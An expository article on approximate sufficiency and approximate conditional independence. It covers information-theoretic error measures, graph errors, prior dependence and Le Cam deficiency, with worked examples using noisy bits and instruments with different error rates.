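# Approximate sufficiency and approximate conditional independence: how errors are measured and how they compound

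## Exact sufficiency, conditional independence and what an error bound promises

A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the information the data hold about an unknown quantity. For estimating a coin's bias from a hundred tosses, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the heads and tails adds no information about the bias. Conditional independence is a closely related idea. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of the two doesn't change the probabilities of the other.

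Exact sufficiency and conditional independence are equations between probabilities. In models of real things, these equations nearly always fail, but often by an amount too small to matter. The theory of approximate sufficiency and approximate conditional independence therefore quantifies the slack, which is the amount by which a condition fails in some stated measure. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the measure and in working out what happens to the slack when a proof uses the condition as a premise.

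### Entropy and mutual information

The usual measures come from information theory. The entropy of a variable X with probabilities p(x) is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log (1/p(x)).

Here log means the logarithm to base 2, which gives entropy in bits. Natural logarithms give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.443 bits. A constant has zero entropy, a fair coin has one bit, and a variable with m equally likely values has log m bits, the most that m values allow. A variable that takes four values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of 1.75 bits. This is also the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the value if you ask about the values in order, starting with the most likely.

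The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the entropy of X given each value of Y, averaged over the values of Y. It is never larger than H(X), but the entropy of X given a particular value of Y can be. Suppose U and Y are independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and X is 1 if at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Then H(X) is 0.811 bits. If Y is 1, X is certain and its entropy falls to zero. If Y is 0, X equals U and its entropy rises to one bit. The average is half a bit.

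The mutual information I(X;Y) is the drop in entropy, H(X) − H(X|Y). It comes out the same with X and Y exchanged.

One small example will serve for most of what follows. X is a fair bit, and Y is a noisy copy of it: Y equals X with probability 1 − q and the opposite bit with probability q. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, presents this set-up as a disk drive that gets each bit wrong with a fixed probability, and engineers call it the binary symmetric channel. Whatever the value of Y, the remaining uncertainty about X is that of a coin with bias q, so

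H(X|Y) = h(q) = q log (1/q) + (1 − q) log (1/(1 − q)).

At q = 0.1 the conditional entropy is 0.469 bits and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. Getting one bit in ten wrong loses nearly half the information, rather than a tenth, because nobody knows which bits are wrong. At q = 1/2 the mutual information is zero. At q = 1 it is a full bit again, since flipping every bit of the copy recovers the original.

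*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies when one model's unobserved variables are functions of another's. It uses the conditional entropy H(Y|X) as the error in the claim that Y is a function of X, because H(Y|X) is zero exactly when X determines Y. For the noisy bit, this error is 0.469 bits.

### Two ways to compare distributions

The KL divergence of P from Q is the expected log ratio of P to Q, with the expectation under P:

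D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence D(P||Q) is zero only if P and Q are equal, and the order of the arguments matters. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that always lands heads. Then D(Q||P) is 1 bit, because a run of heads only gradually makes Q more plausible than P. D(P||Q) is infinite, because P produces tails and a single tail rules out Q. An error bound in KL divergence therefore has to state the direction, since the divergence can be finite in one direction and infinite in the other even for simple distributions.

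Mutual information is the KL divergence of the actual joint distribution of X and Y from the one they would have if they kept their separate distributions but were independent. In the noisy bit at q = 0.1, the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 0.45 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) have 0.05 each. Under independence, all four would have 0.25. The expected log ratio is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, which is again 0.531 bits.

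Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, and it equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)|. For the same comparison it is 0.4, because the event "X and Y agree" has probability 0.9 under the true joint distribution and 0.5 under independence. If someone tries to tell P from Q on one observation, the probability of answering Q when P is true and the probability of answering P when Q is true add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance, here 0.6. Delatte (2022), in *Le Cam's comparison of experiments*, notes that conventions for total variation differ between authors by a factor of two, which is a frequent reason for two published constants to disagree.

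The dependence between X and Y is 0.531 in one measure and 0.4 in the other, so readers can't interpret an "error of 0.4" without knowing which measure was used.

### Conditional independence and the chain rule

X and Y are independent given Z if p(x,y|z) = p(x|z) p(y|z) for every value z that can occur. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is the information X and Y still share once Z is known. It is the mutual information between X and Y within each value of Z, averaged over the distribution of Z. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z, so it is a natural measure of how far they are from conditional independence.

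Conditioning on a variable can create dependence as well as remove it. Xie's *Lecture 4*, a set of course slides on information theory, gives the standard example. X and Y are independent fair coin tosses, each scored 0 or 1, and Z is their sum. The sum is 1 half the time, and then either toss determines the other, so I(X;Y|Z) is half a bit. So neither independence nor near-independence implies conditional independence.

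Three variables form a Markov chain X → Y → Z if p(x,y,z) = p(x) p(y|x) p(z|y), that is, if Z depends on X only through Y. Equivalently, X and Z are independent given Y. This condition is symmetric in X and Z, so Z → Y → X is also a Markov chain, and the arrows do not imply causation.

The tool that does most of the work is the chain rule. It splits the information that a pair carries about X, and the split can go in either order:

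I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

Entropy has a chain rule of the same kind, H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X), and so does KL divergence. If X → Y → Z is a Markov chain, the term I(X;Z|Y) is zero. I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). This is the data-processing inequality. It means that processing Y without further access to X cannot add to the information Y has about X. Equality holds exactly when I(X;Y|Z) is also zero.

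In the noisy-bit example, passing Y through a second, independent flip with probability 0.1 gives Z. Z differs from X when exactly one of the two flips happens, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The information about X falls from 0.531 bits to 0.320 bits. The lost 0.211 bits equal I(X;Y|Z), the information about X that Y could still add for someone who has seen only Z.

The same two lines of algebra also give an approximate theorem. Suppose the Markov condition fails slightly, so that I(X;Z|Y) is not zero but at most ε. Then

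I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) − I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;Y) + ε.

If the premise fails by ε bits, the data-processing inequality fails by at most ε bits. Few results in the subject come so cheaply.

### Sufficient and minimal sufficient statistics

Sufficiency concerns a family of distributions of the data, one for each value of an unknown parameter θ. A statistic T is a function of the data X. By the Fisher–Neyman factorisation, T is sufficient for θ if and only if the probability of the data splits as

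p_θ(x) = g_θ(T(x)) h(x),

where θ enters only through the factor g, and g looks at the data only through T. For n independent tosses with probability θ of heads, a record with k heads has probability θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k). This involves the record only through k, so the number of heads is sufficient, with h equal to 1.

The meaning of the factorisation is clearer from the conditional distribution of the data given T. Given k heads in n tosses, every arrangement has the same probability, 1/C(n, k), which does not depend on θ. Someone who knows only the count could put k heads and n − k tails in random order to produce a record with the same distribution as the real one, whatever θ is. The original record therefore contains no information about θ beyond the count.

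This makes sufficiency a conditional independence. Under any prior distribution on θ, the data X are independent of θ given T, so I(θ;X|T) = 0. Because T is a function of X, the chain rule then gives I(θ;T) = I(θ;X), which is equality in the data-processing inequality. The condition has to hold for every prior. If a prior puts all its weight on one value of θ, there is nothing to learn about θ, and any statistic satisfies the condition, even a constant.

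The complete record is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone does not make a summary short. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. It discards as much of the data as possible without losing any information about θ. It takes the same value on two data sets exactly when the ratio of their probabilities does not depend on θ. For a thousand coin tosses, this reduces 2^1000 possible records to 1,001 possible counts of heads.

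In the noisy-bit example, let the unknown be the bit X, with a fair prior, and let the data be two readings of it, Y₁ and Y₂, each independently wrong with probability 0.1. Together they give 0.742 bits of information about X. Their sum is a minimal sufficient statistic. It takes three values, and when the readings disagree, it doesn't matter for inferring X which one was 1. The first reading alone is not sufficient. It gives 0.531 bits, so under this prior it is ε-sufficient, where ε = 0.211 bits is the information lost.

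Now suppose the second reading is wrong with probability 0.11 instead of 0.1. When the readings disagree, the first is slightly more trustworthy, with odds of about 53 to 47 in its favour. The sum is no longer sufficient, and neither is any other summary shorter than the complete pair, because each of the four possible pairs now gives a different probability for X. Yet keeping only the sum loses about 0.0004 of the 0.728 bits of information that the pair carries about X. The exact definition does not distinguish this loss from the loss from discarding both readings, which is the main reason to want an approximate definition.

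### What to ask of an error bound

In an approximate theorem, if the premises fail by at most ε, the conclusion fails by at most δ, where δ is a function of ε. The theorem's usefulness depends on whether δ goes to zero with ε, whether the bound holds for large ε or only for small, whether δ grows with the number of variables or the number of values each can take, and whether the errors are averages or worst cases. The approximate data-processing inequality above bounds average errors, and it does well on the first three criteria because δ equals ε for every ε, however many values the variables can take.

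Fano's inequality is a more typical case. Suppose someone guesses X from Y and is wrong with probability e, and X has m possible values. Then

H(X|Y) ≤ h(e) + e log (m − 1).

Fano's inequality uses the probability e of guessing X wrongly from Y to bound the uncertainty that remains about X, H(X|Y), in bits. Xie also gives a simpler form that many proofs use, e ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1)/log m. For the noisy bit, the best guess is Y itself, with e = 0.1. The full inequality then holds with equality, as both sides are 0.469 bits, but the simpler form gives only e ≥ −0.531, which is true of any probability. Rearranged, the simpler form is H(X|Y) ≤ 1 + e log m, so even at e = 0, when X can be guessed without error, it allows a full bit of uncertainty. It is useful when H(X|Y) is many bits, but it can't show that a small error has small consequences.

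Even a bound that goes to zero may do so slowly. For a single bit, Fano's bound is 0.081 bits at e = 0.01 and 0.0114 bits at e = 0.001, so reducing e tenfold reduces the bound only about sevenfold. The ratio of the bound to e rises from about 8 to about 11 and grows without limit as e shrinks, so no bound of the form "a constant times e" can replace it.

People often know only an upper limit on e. Putting a large limit into h(e) + e log (m − 1) can give a false bound, because the formula rises only until e reaches 1 − 1/m and then falls. Suppose X is a fair bit and Y is independent of X. A guess is wrong half the time, so e is indeed at most 0.9, but putting 0.9 into the formula gives 0.469 bits, while the conditional entropy is 1 bit. For a bit, the bound holds with an upper limit in place of e only if that limit is at most 1/2, and a statement of the bound that omits this condition is false.

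The bound depends on the number of values, m, through log (m − 1). With e fixed at 0.1, it is 0.469 bits for two values, about 1.47 bits for 1,024 values and about 2.46 bits for a million. Fano's inequality cannot be tightened in general, because Xie exhibits a distribution that attains it, with the error probability spread evenly over the m − 1 wrong values. A continuous variable has no finite m, so a bound of this kind gives no limit without further assumptions. The number of variables matters in a similar way wherever errors add. A thousand premises, each with a slack of 0.001 bits, can allow an error of one bit in the conclusion.

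A small average error can hide a large error in rare cases. Let Z be a flag that is 1 once in a thousand cases. When Z is 0, X and Y are independent fair bits; when Z is 1, they are equal. Then I(X;Y|Z) is only 0.001 bits, even though each variable completely determines the other in the flagged cases. If those are the cases that matter, the average is the wrong measure. A worst-case bound implies an average bound, but the reverse holds only if there is a lower limit on how rare a case can be. For sufficiency, the average is taken over the prior on θ, so a statistic can look nearly sufficient only because the prior gives little weight to the parameter values where it fails. Le Cam's deficiency, which measures how badly one statistical experiment imitates another, does not use these weights. Delatte defines it as the largest total variation error over all parameter values when the imitation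 uses the best single random rule.

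## Measuring the failure of conditional independence in bits

The conditional mutual information I(X;Z|Y) is zero exactly when X and Z are independent given Y. A positive value, such as 0.007 bits, measures how far the true distribution P is from conditional independence. It equals the smallest value of D(P||Q) over all distributions Q in which X and Z are independent given Y. The condition I(X;Z|Y) ≤ ε therefore means that some distribution with exact conditional independence lies within ε bits of P.

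### The nearest conditionally independent distribution

X and Z are independent given Y under Q if Q(x,y,z) = Q(y) Q(x|y) Q(z|y). One such distribution takes all three factors from P:

Q*(x,y,z) = P(y) P(x|y) P(z|y).

A sample from Q* is generated by drawing X and Y from P, then drawing Z from P(Z | Y), ignoring X. Q* therefore has the same joint distributions of (X, Y) and (Y, Z) as P, and lacks only the dependence between X and Z given Y.

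The ratio of P to Q* is P(x,z|y) / (P(x|y) P(z|y)), and the expected logarithm of this ratio under P is I(X;Z|Y) by definition. So D(P||Q*) = I(X;Z|Y). It remains to show that no other conditionally independent Q is closer. For any such Q,

log (P/Q) = log (P/Q*) + log (P(y)/Q(y)) + log (P(x|y)/Q(x|y)) + log (P(z|y)/Q(z|y)).

Taking expectations under P gives

D(P||Q) = I(X;Z|Y) + D(P_Y||Q_Y) + Σ P(y) D(P(X|y)||Q(X|y)) + Σ P(y) D(P(Z|y)||Q(Z|y)),

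where both sums run over the values of Y. The last three terms are KL divergences or averages of them, so they cannot be negative. They are all zero only when Q takes its three factors from P, which makes Q* the unique minimiser. Ibinson, Linden and Winter (2006), in *Robustness of quantum Markov chains*, give essentially this proof, though their displayed formula for the minimiser has P(z|x) as its last factor, a misprint for P(z|y).

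Suppose Y is a fair bit, and X and Z are two readings of it, each wrong with probability 0.1. If the errors were independent, both readings would be wrong with probability 0.01. Suppose a common cause raises this to 0.02. Then I(X;Z|Y) is 0.0073 bits, and Q* is the model with the same error rates but independent errors. Each observation of the three variables gives, on average, 0.0073 bits of evidence against Q*. It takes about 136 observations to collect one bit, enough to double the odds against Q*.

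If someone also sets the error rate of Z to 0.12, their model is 0.0102 bits from P. The wrong rate accounts for 0.0029 bits, and assuming independence accounts for the other 0.0073, which no choice of rates can remove.

### Graphs with more variables

A Bayesian network states many conditional independences at once. It is a directed graph without cycles, with one node for each variable, and the parents of a variable are the nodes with arrows into it. P satisfies the graph if it equals the product of P(x_i | parents of x_i) over all the variables. Wentworth and Lorell define the error of a graph as the KL divergence of P from this product:

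error = D(P || Π P(x_i | parents of x_i)).

To split the error, list the variables in an order that puts parents before their children. The chain rule writes P as the product of P(x_i | all earlier variables). Dividing one product by the other and taking the expected logarithm gives one term per variable:

error = Σ I(X_i; earlier variables | parents of X_i).

Each term is the information that the earlier variables still give about X_i once its parents are known. A large term shows where the graph lacks an arrow, but changing the order of the variables can change the individual terms without changing their sum. If two variables are copies of one fair bit and the graph has no arrow between them, the error is one bit, and it appears in the term for whichever copy comes later in the order.

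The graph error also measures how far P is from the nearest distribution that satisfies the graph exactly. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if any distribution Q satisfies the graph, then D(P||Q) is at least the graph error. The proof is the one above with more factors. D(P||Q) minus the graph error is a sum of average divergences between the conditional distributions of P and those of Q, given the parents. This makes a graph error easy to bound from above, because any Q that satisfies the graph gives a bound, even if nobody can compute the true conditional probabilities.

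With three variables, the graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z all give the product Q*, so they have the same error, I(X;Z|Y). The graph X → Y ← Z gives P(x) P(z) P(y|x,z), and its error is I(X;Z). When X and Z are fair coin tosses and Y is their sum, this graph has zero error and the other three have an error of half a bit.

The error of a graph can be large even when the errors for pairs of its variables are small. Suppose a graph has arrows from Y to each of X₁, X₂ and X₃ and no others. Given Y, let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₃ be 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of the three bits are independent given Y, so every pairwise error is zero. But X₁ and X₂ together determine X₃, so I(X₃; X₁,X₂|Y) is one bit, which is the error of the graph.

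The error is a sum of non-negative terms, so there are simple rules for combining graphs. A later section uses these rules to add up errors.

### When one variable determines another

"X determines Y" doesn't look like a conditional independence, but Wentworth and Lorell write it as one. They put two copies of Y in the graph Y ← X → Y, which states that the copies are independent given X. A variable can be independent of its own copy only if it is constant, so the graph holds exactly only if each value of X fixes the value of Y. The error in the approximate case follows from the theorem:

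I(Y;Y|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Y) = H(Y|X),

since nothing about Y remains uncertain once Y is given. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is thus the same kind of error as I(X;Z|Y), and a proof can add the two together.

Wentworth and Lorell compute one such error for two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin whose bias has a uniform prior on the interval from 0 to 1. The median of the first batch (in effect, whether heads or tails had the majority) has a conditional entropy of 0.058 bits given the second batch. As a rough check, they note that the median is in real doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has prior probability 0.06, and the uncertainty there is up to one bit.

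### Sufficiency with an error

For a statistic T of the data X and an unknown parameter θ, sufficiency is independence of θ and X given T. The matching approximate definition calls T ε-sufficient if

I(θ;X|T) ≤ ε.

T is a function of X, so I(θ;T|X) is zero, and expanding I(θ;X,T) by the chain rule in both orders gives

I(θ;X|T) = I(θ;X) − I(θ;T).

The failure of conditional independence, measured in bits, is exactly the information about θ that the summary T loses. This also holds when T is partly random, provided the randomness does not depend on θ.

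The loss is also the average of D(P(θ|X)||P(θ|T)), the divergence of the posterior given the full data from the posterior given the summary. This form is closer to what a user of the statistic would notice. In the earlier example of two readings with error rates 0.1 and 0.11, the average loss of about 0.0004 bits comes entirely from the 19 per cent of cases in which the readings disagree, where the divergence is 0.002 bits. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) relates the same two forms, information loss and divergence between conditional distributions, for a family of divergences that includes KL. It uses them to assess encoders, which are learned functions that turn data into shorter representations.

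Allowing some error can halve the memory a summary needs. Hayashi and Tan (2016), in *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, asked how many bits a summary of n independent observations needs for a decoder to rebuild the distribution of the data, with the error averaged over a prior. For coin tosses, the exact count of heads takes about log n bits, and an approximate summary takes about half as many. For a million tosses, this is roughly 10 bits instead of 20, up to an additive constant. The saving is possible because n tosses locate the bias only to within about 1/√n, so the last digits of the count carry little information about it. Hayashi and Tan also proved that accepting a larger fixed error does not reduce the leading term.

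### Dependence on the prior

Computing I(θ;X|T) requires a prior for θ. Exact sufficiency requires this loss to be zero under every prior, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* includes that condition in its definition. If θ has finitely many possible values, it is enough to check one prior that gives every value positive probability. If the loss is zero under that prior, X has the same distribution given T for every θ, so the loss is zero under every other prior too.

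This shortcut fails when the loss is small but not zero. Suppose the data reveal whether θ is 0 or 1, and T is a constant. T loses one bit under a uniform prior, but only 0.0114 bits under a prior that gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.001.

Which of two statistics is better can also depend on the prior. Suppose θ is 1, 2 or 3, the data reveal its value, and only one bit can be stored. Under prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, recording whether θ is 1 loses 0.07 bits. Under prior probabilities of 0.01, 0.49 and 0.5, recording whether θ is 1 loses 0.99 bits, while recording whether θ is 3 loses only 0.07.

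This matters to people who choose statistics by maximising mutual information. The practice is common in approximate Bayesian computation, which fits a model by comparing summaries of simulated and real data. Chen and colleagues claimed that the sufficiency of statistics learned in this way is insensitive to the prior. *Unifying Summary Statistic Selection for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2022) disputes this, arguing that the claim holds if the likelihood belongs to the exponential family and the candidates include the sufficient statistics, but that otherwise the maximiser is only the best candidate on average. The restriction to the exponential family is too strong, because the largest of a set of draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and θ is sufficient even though that family is not exponential. But the paper is right to object, since if none of the candidates is sufficient,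 the prior determines which errors count, as in the one-bit example.

Requiring I(θ;X|T) ≤ ε for every prior is one way to remove the dependence on the prior. This condition is much stronger, and a loss computed under one prior does not establish it.

### What a small average hides

Even with the prior settled, the slack is an average over the variable after the bar. *Structure of states which satisfy strong subadditivity of quantum entropy with equality* builds this into its definition of conditional mutual information:

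I(X;Z|Y) = Σ P(y) I(X;Z|Y=y).

A rare value of Y can have a large slack but barely affect the sum. In the earlier example, where the flag equals 1 in one of every thousand cases, the slack averages 0.001 bits overall but is 1 bit in the flagged cases.

For the coin medians, the uncertainty also varies widely around its average of 0.058 bits. Nearly a full bit of uncertainty about the first median remains when the second batch contains exactly 500 heads, but less than 0.0001 bits remain when it contains 600.

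A small average still limits the slack at each value of Y with positive probability. No term of the sum is negative, so P(y) I(X;Z|Y=y) ≤ ε for each y, and the slack at y is at most ε/P(y). For the flagged cases this bound is 0.001/0.001 = 1 bit, which is the true value. The same reasoning covers any event that depends only on Y, so a proof that restricts attention to such an event, with probability p, has to divide its slack by p. If Y has 1,024 equally likely values, the slack at any one of them could be 1,024 times the average. If Y is continuous, each value has probability zero, so this bound places no limit on the slack there.

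Markov's inequality gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of values. It limits the probability of drawing a value of Y at which the slack is t or more:

P(I(X;Z|Y=y) ≥ t) ≤ ε/t.

If the average slack is at most ε, the slack is t or more with probability at most ε/t, because such values contribute at least t times their total probability to the average. With an average slack of 0.01 bits, at most 10 per cent of cases can have a slack of 0.1 bits or more, and at most 1 per cent can have a slack of a full bit. Setting t to √ε shows that the slack is below √ε with probability at least 1 − √ε. To be sure that the slack is under 0.01 bits in at least 99 per cent of cases, it is enough for the average to be 0.0001 bits. So guaranteeing a small slack for most individual values requires a much smaller average than guaranteeing it only on average. Without further information the bound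 can't be improved, because the slack may be t in a fraction ε/t of cases and zero in the rest.

*Algorithmic Statistics* uses this argument to get from sufficiency on average to sufficiency for individual data sets, in a theory that measures information by the length of the shortest computer program. In that theory, a computable sufficient statistic loses information of order k or less with probability at least 1 − 1/k. The proof first shows that the loss on a single data set cannot fall far below zero, because Markov's inequality requires a quantity that is never negative. With ordinary probabilities, the inequality likewise applies to I(X;Z|Y=y), which is never negative, but not directly to the log ratio for a single outcome x, y, z, which can be negative.

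### Why other distances give other answers

The theorem about the nearest distribution depends on P being the first argument of the divergence. To compare the two orders, suppose Y is constant, so that conditional independence reduces to ordinary independence. Let X and Z always be equal, taking the value 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. With P first, the nearest independent distribution, Q*, keeps the marginal distributions of X and Z under P. The divergence is then I(X;Z), which is 0.469 bits.

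If the order is reversed, D(Q*||P) is infinite, because X and Z differ with probability 0.18 under Q* but never under P. D(Q||P) is finite only if X and Z are also always equal under Q, and independent variables are always equal only if both are constant. The independent Q that minimizes D(Q||P) sets both to 0, which gives a divergence of log (1/0.9) = 0.152 bits.

Minimizing total variation distance from P over independent pairs gives yet another distribution, in which each variable is 1 with probability 0.051. Its distance from P is 0.097, compared with 0.18 for Q*.

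D(P||Q) is large when Q gives low probability to things that happen under P, so the nearest Q has to cover everything that happens under P. D(Q||P) is large when Q gives probability to things that are rare under P, so the nearest Q may leave out much of what happens under P. Total variation treats the two kinds of discrepancy alike. It also has no exact chain rule, so a graph error in total variation doesn't split into one term per variable. The chain rule still holds for the reversed divergence, D(Q||P), but the averages are over Q, and the minimiser is no longer a product of factors of P.

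Published error criteria take relative entropy in different directions. For instance, Hayashi and Tan put the rebuilt distribution first and the true one second. They treat total variation as a separate criterion with its own proofs. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound on total variation from a KL bound in either direction, but no general inequality gives a bound on I(X;Z|Y) from a bound on D(Q||P).

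### The quantum case

For quantum systems A, B and C, the equality between conditional mutual information and distance fails. Ibinson and colleagues proved that I(A;C|B) never exceeds the relative entropy to the nearest state with exact conditional independence (a quantum Markov state), but can be far smaller. *Quantum conditional mutual information and approximate Markov chains* (Fawzi and Renner, 2014) instead bounds how well C can be recovered if it is lost. Some operation on B alone rebuilds C so that the new state of the three systems has a fidelity of at least 2^(−I(A;C|B)/2) with the original. Fidelity is 1 for identical states and 0 for perfectly distinguishable ones, so 0.01 bits of conditional mutual information guarantee a fidelity of at least 0.9965. The rebuilt state need not be a Markov state, so this bound is compatible with the large distances that Ibinson and colleagues found.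 *Entropic measures of quantum information* (Rubboli, Regula and colleagues, 2026) reviews later versions, including one that becomes the classical equality when the systems are classical. It lists as open whether some weaker distance to the Markov states could bound I(A;C|B) from below. Two preprints replace the inequality with exact formulas. *Quantum data processing equality* (Yang, 2026) gives the remainder that the recovery bound discards, for full-rank states of finite dimension, and *Exact characterizations for quantum conditional mutual information and some other entropies* (Zhou, 2026) gives a rapidly converging sum of visibly non-negative terms. Yang credits the results to work with the language models GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and GPT-6 Astra Pro, and the proofs deserve an independent check before anyone builds on them.

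## Measuring the failure of sufficiency by its cost to decisions

A physicist can estimate the half-life of carbon-14 by counting the decays in two hours or by measuring how long a fixed number of decays takes. *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) uses this example to introduce the problem of comparing experiments. Conditional mutual information, I(θ;X|T), doesn't solve this problem because it needs T to be a summary of X, and neither the count nor the time is a summary of the other. Lucien Le Cam compared such experiments by how closely someone with data from one could simulate data from the other without knowing θ.

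### Deficiency

Let E be a statistical experiment with distributions P_θ, and F another with distributions Q_θ, over the same parameter values. A kernel K turns each observation from E into a random output, and KP_θ denotes the distribution of that output when θ is the true value. The deficiency of E with respect to F is

δ(E,F) = inf_K sup_θ TV(KP_θ, Q_θ),

where TV is total variation distance. For each kernel, the formula takes the parameter value at which the imitation is worst. It then takes the smallest such error over all kernels (strictly, the infimum, since there may be no best kernel). One kernel has to serve for every θ, because whoever applies it doesn't know θ.

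Total variation and deficiency both lie between 0 and 1 here. *A note on the Hajek-LeCam bound* (Liese and Steinke, 1997) uses a distance twice as large. *Comparison of quantum channels and quantum statistical experiments* (Jenčová, 2016) also doubles the distance and puts the target experiment first, so its δ(F,E) = 0.10 is δ(E,F) = 0.05 in the notation above. As Delatte points out, Le Cam's 1986 book doubles the total variation but halves the deficiency, so its deficiencies equal the ones used here.

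Anyone with the data X can compute a statistic T from it, so the deficiency of X with respect to T is zero, while the deficiency of T with respect to X measures how far T is from sufficient. Liese and Steinke proved that T is sufficient exactly when, for every finite set of parameter values and every ε > 0, some kernel rebuilds the data from T to within ε.

### Two instruments with different error rates

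Suppose θ is a bit. Instrument A reports it wrongly with probability 0.10, and instrument B with probability 0.15.

Flipping A's reading with probability r gives a result that is wrong with probability 0.1(1 − r) + 0.9r = 0.1 + 0.8r. When r = 1/16, this equals B's error rate of 0.15 whichever value θ has, so A's reading can be made to reproduce B's exactly, and δ(A,B) = 0.

Randomly flipping B's reading can't turn B into A, because the flip probability would have to be −1/14. Leaving B's reading unchanged gives a total variation distance of 0.05 from A for either value of θ, so δ(B,A) is at most 0.05.

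No kernel does better. Suppose a kernel outputs 1 with probability a when B reads 0, and with probability b when B reads 1. Its output is wrong with probability 0.85a + 0.15b if θ = 0, and with probability 0.15(1 − a) + 0.85(1 − b) if θ = 1. These probabilities sum to 1 − 0.7(b − a), which is at least 0.3, while A's two error probabilities sum to 0.2. So for at least one value of θ, the kernel's error probability exceeds A's by at least 0.05, and the total variation distance for that θ is at least 0.05. Therefore δ(B,A) = 0.05.

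If the instruments have flip rates q < q′ ≤ 1/2, the same argument gives a deficiency of q′ − q for the noisier one and zero for the other.

### From imitation to decisions

A decision rule chooses an action based on the data, possibly at random. A loss function measures how bad each action is for each θ, and the risk of a rule at θ is its expected loss when θ is the true value. In the ordering that David Blackwell introduced in 1951, E is at least as informative as F if, for every bounded loss and every rule based on F, some rule based on E has no greater risk at any θ.

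The Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem states that, for finite experiments, E is at least as informative as F exactly when δ(E,F) = 0. If δ(E,F) = 0, some kernel turns data from E into data from F, so a person with E can apply the kernel and then use any rule meant for F. The converse needs the minimax theorem, which allows a minimum and a maximum to be swapped, to show that if every kernel fails at some θ, there is a single decision problem in which F does better than E.

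Many pairs of experiments have no order. Suppose instrument C reports θ correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise shows a blank. Someone who has to guess θ is wrong with probability 0.10 using A and 0.15 using C. But if a wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs 0.05, the best expected cost is 0.05 with A (always decline) and 0.015 with C (decline on a blank). Deficiency can still be measured in each direction. Replacing each of C's blanks with a fair coin toss shows that δ(C,A) is at most 0.05. Replacing A's reading with a blank at random, with probability 0.3, shows that δ(A,C) is at most 0.07. Short calculations like the one for B show that both values are exact.

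Le Cam's randomisation criterion, from 1964, extends the theorem to positive deficiencies. It states that δ(E,F) ≤ ε exactly when, for every loss with values between 0 and 1 and every rule based on F, some rule based on E has a risk at most ε higher at every θ. The forward direction again follows from applying the kernel to the data from E and then using the rule based on F. The kernel's output is within ε of F in total variation at every θ, so the expected loss changes by at most ε. For A and B, guessing θ with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer gives risks of 0.10 and 0.15, which differ by 0.05, the most the criterion allows.

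For a loss with a different range, the allowance is ε times the width of the range. If a bad decision costs up to £1 million, a deficiency of 0.05 allows up to £50,000 of additional expected loss. There is no guarantee for an unbounded loss, such as squared error on an unlimited scale.

Published versions of the criterion need checking. Mariucci states it for losses between −1 and 1 without doubling ε. But with a loss of −1 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the risks of A and B are −0.8 and −0.7, which differ by twice the deficiency. In Mariucci's formula for δ(E,F), the rule on E is also chosen before the rule on F, so one rule would have to match every rule on F. Delatte gives the correct order and adds that if the deficiency is strictly less than ε, the rule on E need not depend on the loss.

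For finite experiments, Jenčová restates the criterion using only guessing games. A referee draws a label from known probabilities, draws θ from a distribution that depends on the label, and runs the experiment with that θ. A player sees the data and guesses the label. In the normalisation used here, δ(E,F) ≤ ε exactly when, in every such game, the best success probability with F exceeds the best with E by at most ε times the best success probability of a player who sees θ itself. If the label is θ, drawn by a fair coin toss, the success probabilities are 0.90 with A and 0.85 with B. Comparing ordinary payoffs is not enough for quantum experiments, so Jenčová's version gives the player a second system that carries information about the label.

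### Le Cam distance and the triangle inequality

The Le Cam distance is the larger of the two deficiencies:

Δ(E,F) = max(δ(E,F), δ(F,E)).

For A and B it is 0.05. It can be zero for experiments that look different, such as recording each of a hundred coin tosses and recording only the number of heads.

Deficiencies add up along a sequence of imitations. For three experiments E, F and G with distributions P_θ, Q_θ and R_θ,

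δ(E,G) ≤ δ(E,F) + δ(F,G).

The proof needs only the fact that applying a kernel K to two distributions P and Q cannot increase their total variation distance. For any event S, let K(x,S) be the probability that K turns x into an output in S. Then KP(S) − KQ(S) is the expectation of K(x,S) under P minus its expectation under Q, which is at most TV(P,Q) because K(x,S) lies between 0 and 1.

Now choose K so that KP_θ is within δ(E,F) + η of Q_θ for every θ, and L so that LQ_θ is within δ(F,G) + η of R_θ, where η is any small positive number. Apply K and then L. By the ordinary triangle inequality for total variation,

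TV(LKP_θ, R_θ) ≤ TV(LKP_θ, LQ_θ) + TV(LQ_θ, R_θ) ≤ TV(KP_θ, Q_θ) + TV(LQ_θ, R_θ).

The right-hand side is at most δ(E,F) + δ(F,G) + 2η for every θ. Letting η go to zero proves the inequality, and repeating the argument extends it to any number of steps. Applying the inequality in both directions gives the same result for Δ.

The sum can't be improved as a general bound, because the deficiency sometimes equals it. An instrument with flip rate 0.20 imitates B with deficiency 0.05, B imitates A with deficiency 0.05, and the 0.20 instrument imitates A with deficiency 0.10. In other cases the sum is far too large. Going from A to B and back gives a bound of 0.05 on δ(A,A), but δ(A,A) is zero.

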